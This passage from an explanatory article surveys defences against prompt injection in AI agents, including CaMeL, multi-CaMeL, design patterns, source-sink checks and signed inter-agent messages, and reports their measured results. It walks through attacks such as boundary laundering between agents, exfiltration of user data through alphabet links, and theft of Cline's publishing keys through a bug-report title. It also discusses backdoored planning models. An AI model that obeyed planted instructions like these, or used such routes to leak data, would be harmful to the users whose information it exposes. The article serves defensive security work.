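*AutoDojo* retested CaMeL and another defence, DRIFT, on tasks from AgentDojo with five models. With either defence, AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded in 0% to 6.4% of cases, depending on the model, and attacks reworded to get past the defence succeeded in 0% to 4.4%. Without a defence, the fixed attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash in 50.4% of cases and the reworded attacks in 34.7%.

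Agents protected this way finish less of their work. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the loss on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which one agent delegates professional tasks to four specialised agents. Adding CaMeL to every agent lowered the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was 13.4 points, so the loss may shrink as models improve.

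Part of the difficulty is that CaMeL's planning model has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing that output. An ordinary agent can work out a search result's format by looking at it, but for CaMeL the researchers had to add a description of the output format to every tool. CaMeL can also be slow. *ToolFence* (2026), which presents another system for authorising tool calls, found it much slower than defences that only filter text or change the prompt.

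### Six patterns and what they forbid

CaMeL is one of several ways to restrict an agent. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on today's kind of language model. They propose building agents for narrower jobs. Once such an agent has read untrusted text, its design should make it impossible for that text to trigger a consequential action. They describe six patterns:

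| Pattern | What it forbids | What an attacker may still achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Actions outside a fixed list; showing the results of actions to the model | A listed action that the user didn't want, if the attack is in the request itself |
| Plan, then execute | Changing the list of actions after reading outside data | False content in a planned action, such as the text of an email |
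| Map-reduce | Processing documents together; passing unchecked text from them to the next stage | Wrong treatment of the attacker's own document |
| Dual model | Showing outside text to the model that has tools | False values from the quarantined model |
| Code, then execute (used by CaMeL) | Adding steps to a program after reading outside data | False values in the program's planned steps |
| Context minimisation | Keeping the user's prompt in the context window after it has served its purpose | Influence over the first step, such as a database search |

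An assistant that organises files on a computer illustrates the choice between these patterns. With an action selector, text in a file cannot affect the assistant, but the assistant can do only what its developers foresaw. If the assistant can instead plan with general commands for finding and moving files, an injection could make it move private files to a public drive. A safer version gives each file to a separate quarantined model that can answer only yes or no, or name a category. A malicious file can then affect only where the assistant puts that file. This works for sorting downloads, but not for tasks that require comparing files.

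### Guarding the way out

For ChatGPT, OpenAI leaves the agent freer and concentrates on dangerous actions, using an older method from software security called source-sink analysis. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the system, such as a web page it reads. A sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party. An attack needs both, so a developer can look for every path from a source to a sink and block it.

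OpenAI's Safe Url check guards against one kind of harmful action, sending private information out of a conversation. When it detects that an agent is about to do this, the software either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to find another way. OpenAI applies the same check when the Atlas browser opens or bookmarks a page, and when its Deep Research agent searches the web or opens a page.

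Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI began offering to personal accounts in June 2026, places stricter limits on ChatGPT's outgoing network requests. ChatGPT can still read an injection, which could make its answer wrong. In *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, Willison welcomed the mode because its limits don't depend on an AI model's judgement. He also pointed out that its existence implies that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attacker. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, says the mode is for people at elevated risk, who may accept losing some features.

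### Keeping labels between agents

A label is useful only if it stays with the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed how a label can get lost even when CaMeL protects every agent in a system. They planted an instruction in a database of job applications to email the applicants' details to an outside address. A user then asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of some of the applications on Slack. The coordinating agent got the applications from a database agent and passed a summary to a third agent, which could send messages.

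The database agent and the coordinating agent both handled this text as data, and their plans didn't change. But the coordinating agent then put the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. An agent treats such a request as coming from its user, so the messaging agent's planning model treated the planted text as a trusted instruction and added a step that emailed the details to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. In the invoice pipeline, a fraudster's claim similarly became an order.

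They also prove that the problem is general for agents arranged in a tree, where each parent calls its children as tools. If at least one tool returns untrusted data and the agents can pass one tool's result to another, there is always some user request for which outside data can change the system's plan, though not necessarily every request is vulnerable.

Multi-CaMeL, the proposed solution, gives each parent agent two channels to its children. One carries instructions, which the child's planning model reads. The other carries named values from outside sources, which the child's program can use but its planning model can't read. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and it keeps the labels attached to the values. In the example, the messaging agent would be instructed to send the contents of a variable to Julie. The summary she received would contain a strange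 sentence, but nothing would be sent to the attacker.

To test this, the researchers adapted AgentDojo so that a coordinating agent had to delegate each task to specialised agents. For each model, the table shows the share of 949 attacked tasks in which the attack succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
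| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

With CaMeL in each agent, every successful attack used boundary laundering. On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL's task completion rate was on average 3.2 percentage points lower than with CaMeL in each agent, but only 0.85 points lower with the two strongest models.

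The experiment shows little about how much the newest models gain from CaMeL, because the test was too easy for GPT-5.5, which resisted all these attacks without it. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger adaptive attacks might succeed. For a model like GPT-5.5, CaMeL's main benefit is that its protection doesn't depend on the wording of an attack.

All the tests also ran without security policies, so the results measure only whether outside text could change the plan. Protecting the plan would not have stopped the invoice fraud. Under multi-CaMeL, the fraudster's account number would reach the payment agent labeled as coming from an invoice, and the agent would still pay unless a policy made the interpreter reject such numbers.

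Outside data can also determine which branch of an existing plan the system follows. Suppose the plan is to pay at once if the invoice includes a note that the finance department has approved the new account, and otherwise to ask an employee. The fraudster only has to add that note to trigger the payment.

### What a signature proves

Another approach is to attach evidence of origin to whole messages. Paul and Nandy tested a six-agent pipeline in which each message between agents carried a cryptographic signature and a provenance record. The record listed the agent that wrote the message, the task it was working on and the earlier contributors. Receiving agents set aside any unsigned message.

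They also tested screening every message that entered or left an agent. Software checked each message's format and length, and a small classifier looked for instructions in it. The table shows how often injections succeeded with each defence on its own.

| Defence | Injections in documents and other tool outputs | Injections in messages between agents |
|---|---|---|
| Safety instructions only | 43% | 31% |
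| Signed messages with provenance | 43% | 2.8% |
| Checks at each boundary | 9.5% | 31% |

Signing and checking together added about 225 milliseconds to a job with 15 messages, or less than 5% of its running time. The classifier had a false-positive rate of 2.3%.

A valid signature shows which agent sent a message and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the message is true or that nobody deceived the sender. In the invoice pipeline, the agent that read the forged invoice would have signed its summary correctly, and the planner would have accepted it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes a similar point about credentials, which may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there.

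This makes the fall to 2.8% hard to explain. Four attacks make up the figure for messages between agents. In one, which succeeded 36% of the time without signing, a compromised agent puts instructions in its own output. That agent could presumably sign the output like any other message. In another, an agent writes such long messages that they push the receiving agent's standing instructions out of its context window. This attack succeeded 28% of the time, and Paul and Nandy don't list it among those that signing prevents. If it still worked equally often and the other three never did, the average would be

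28% / 4 = 7%,

well above 2.8%. Perhaps most of the test messages lacked valid signatures, in which case the result shows that signing stops forged messages, which is its normal purpose. It is also odd that the boundary checks had no effect on injections between agents, since they covered those messages too.

The provenance record could give more protection than the signature if the receiving software had a policy that used it. For example, a company could forbid any message based on an invoice from changing a supplier's bank details. But a record for a whole message is less precise than a label on each value. Almost every summary in the invoice pipeline depends on an invoice, so a strict policy would block legitimate tasks, whereas multi-CaMeL could block only the account number.

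### What the guarantees leave open

If CaMeL's interpreter works correctly and labels all outside data, untrusted text cannot add a step to the plan, and no tool call can violate the policy. An attacker can still feed false data into actions the policy permits. For example, if an assistant emails its owner's schedule to a manager, a malicious calendar invitation could change what the email says but not who receives it.

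People also have to write the policies and keep them up to date. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking such rules through himself.

Claude's tool for fetching web pages shows how a policy can fail even when software enforces it perfectly. Willison reports that the tool could open only web addresses that the user had entered, that a search had returned, or that were linked from a page it had already fetched. This rule was meant to stop an injection from putting private data into a new address. A researcher, Ayush Paul, got around it by building a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and getting Claude to spell out private information by choosing links. He obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages.

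Microsoft's Copilot Cowork had a similar gap. Its agents could email the user's own inbox without approval, and these emails could include images from outside websites. When the user opened such an email, the request for the image could carry private data to an attacker, even though the user was the email's only recipient.

A design can also overlook connections between components. The developers of Cline, a coding tool, used an agent to sort bug reports from the public. The agent could run commands but had no access to the keys for publishing new versions. However, its workflow shared a store of temporary files with the workflow that had the keys. The researcher Adnan Khan showed that an injection in the title of a bug report could plant files in that store, which would then steal the keys. Cline was slow to respond to his report, and an anonymous attacker published an unauthorised version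 of the tool. That version installed OpenClaw on users' computers but did nothing worse.

Many policies ask a person to decide in doubtful cases, but people approve too many requests. In a test reported by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code, and one routine permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They may have been less careful than they would be with their own files, but the result suggests that frequent requests for approval add little protection. Even a careful person can miss an attack. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an injection could use invisible characters to hide private data in an email draft.

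These designs trust the planning model, so they are more exposed if that model has been poisoned. If it had a backdoor, something in the user's own request could trigger it and make the model write a harmful program. The policy would still apply to each step, but its protection would depend on the exact rules. A policy that allowed email only to the user's contacts would stop the program from writing to the attacker. A policy that blocked only addresses from untrusted data might not, because the planning model could write the attacker's address into the program itself. A backdoor in the quarantined model would add less risk, since the design already assumes that outside text may take control of that model.

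The designs also work poorly for some tasks. An agent that analyses a company's database would normally look at the first results, notice that something is missing and search again. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that it can't do this if no model may see the results. A programmer looking for a bug also needs to see the result of each test to choose the next one. If a user asks an assistant to do whatever a colleague's email requests, the instructions are in the untrusted text, so the planning model can't write a program for them without reading the email or guessing its contents.

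### How widely companies use such designs

There seems to be no survey of how many agents in use in late 2026 have these protections. Most public examples offer only partial protection. Safe Url and the restrictions on Claude's web tool each guard particular routes by which data could leak. Google announced in May 2026 that its personal agent Gemini Spark would run each task in a new, isolated virtual machine and send its traffic through a gateway that enforces rules against data leaks.

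Fuller separation has been used for narrow jobs. ConductorOne's *Splitting AI Agents to Contain Prompt Injection* describes an extended version of the dual-model pattern in the company's own product, where agents approve or deny employees' requests for access to software. The company says it gives several agents different levels of clearance, so that an agent compromised by a request cannot reach the most important controls.

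Claude Code, a much more general agent, relies on a model's judgement instead. Since August 2026, most of its paid plans have defaulted to auto mode, in which a separate model reviews each action and blocks those that seem dangerous or appear to come from hostile text. Anthropic reports that auto mode would have blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its test with human reviewers. In a separate evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its three newest models in auto mode.

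Rehberger's malicious archive got past auto mode later that month. In a few runs, Claude noticed that something was wrong and tried to stop the harmful program, but auto mode blocked the command. Rehberger and Willison both recommend running coding agents in a sandbox with limited network access and no passwords or keys within reach. Users don't always take such precautions, as the 82 public OpenClaw configurations without a sandbox showed.
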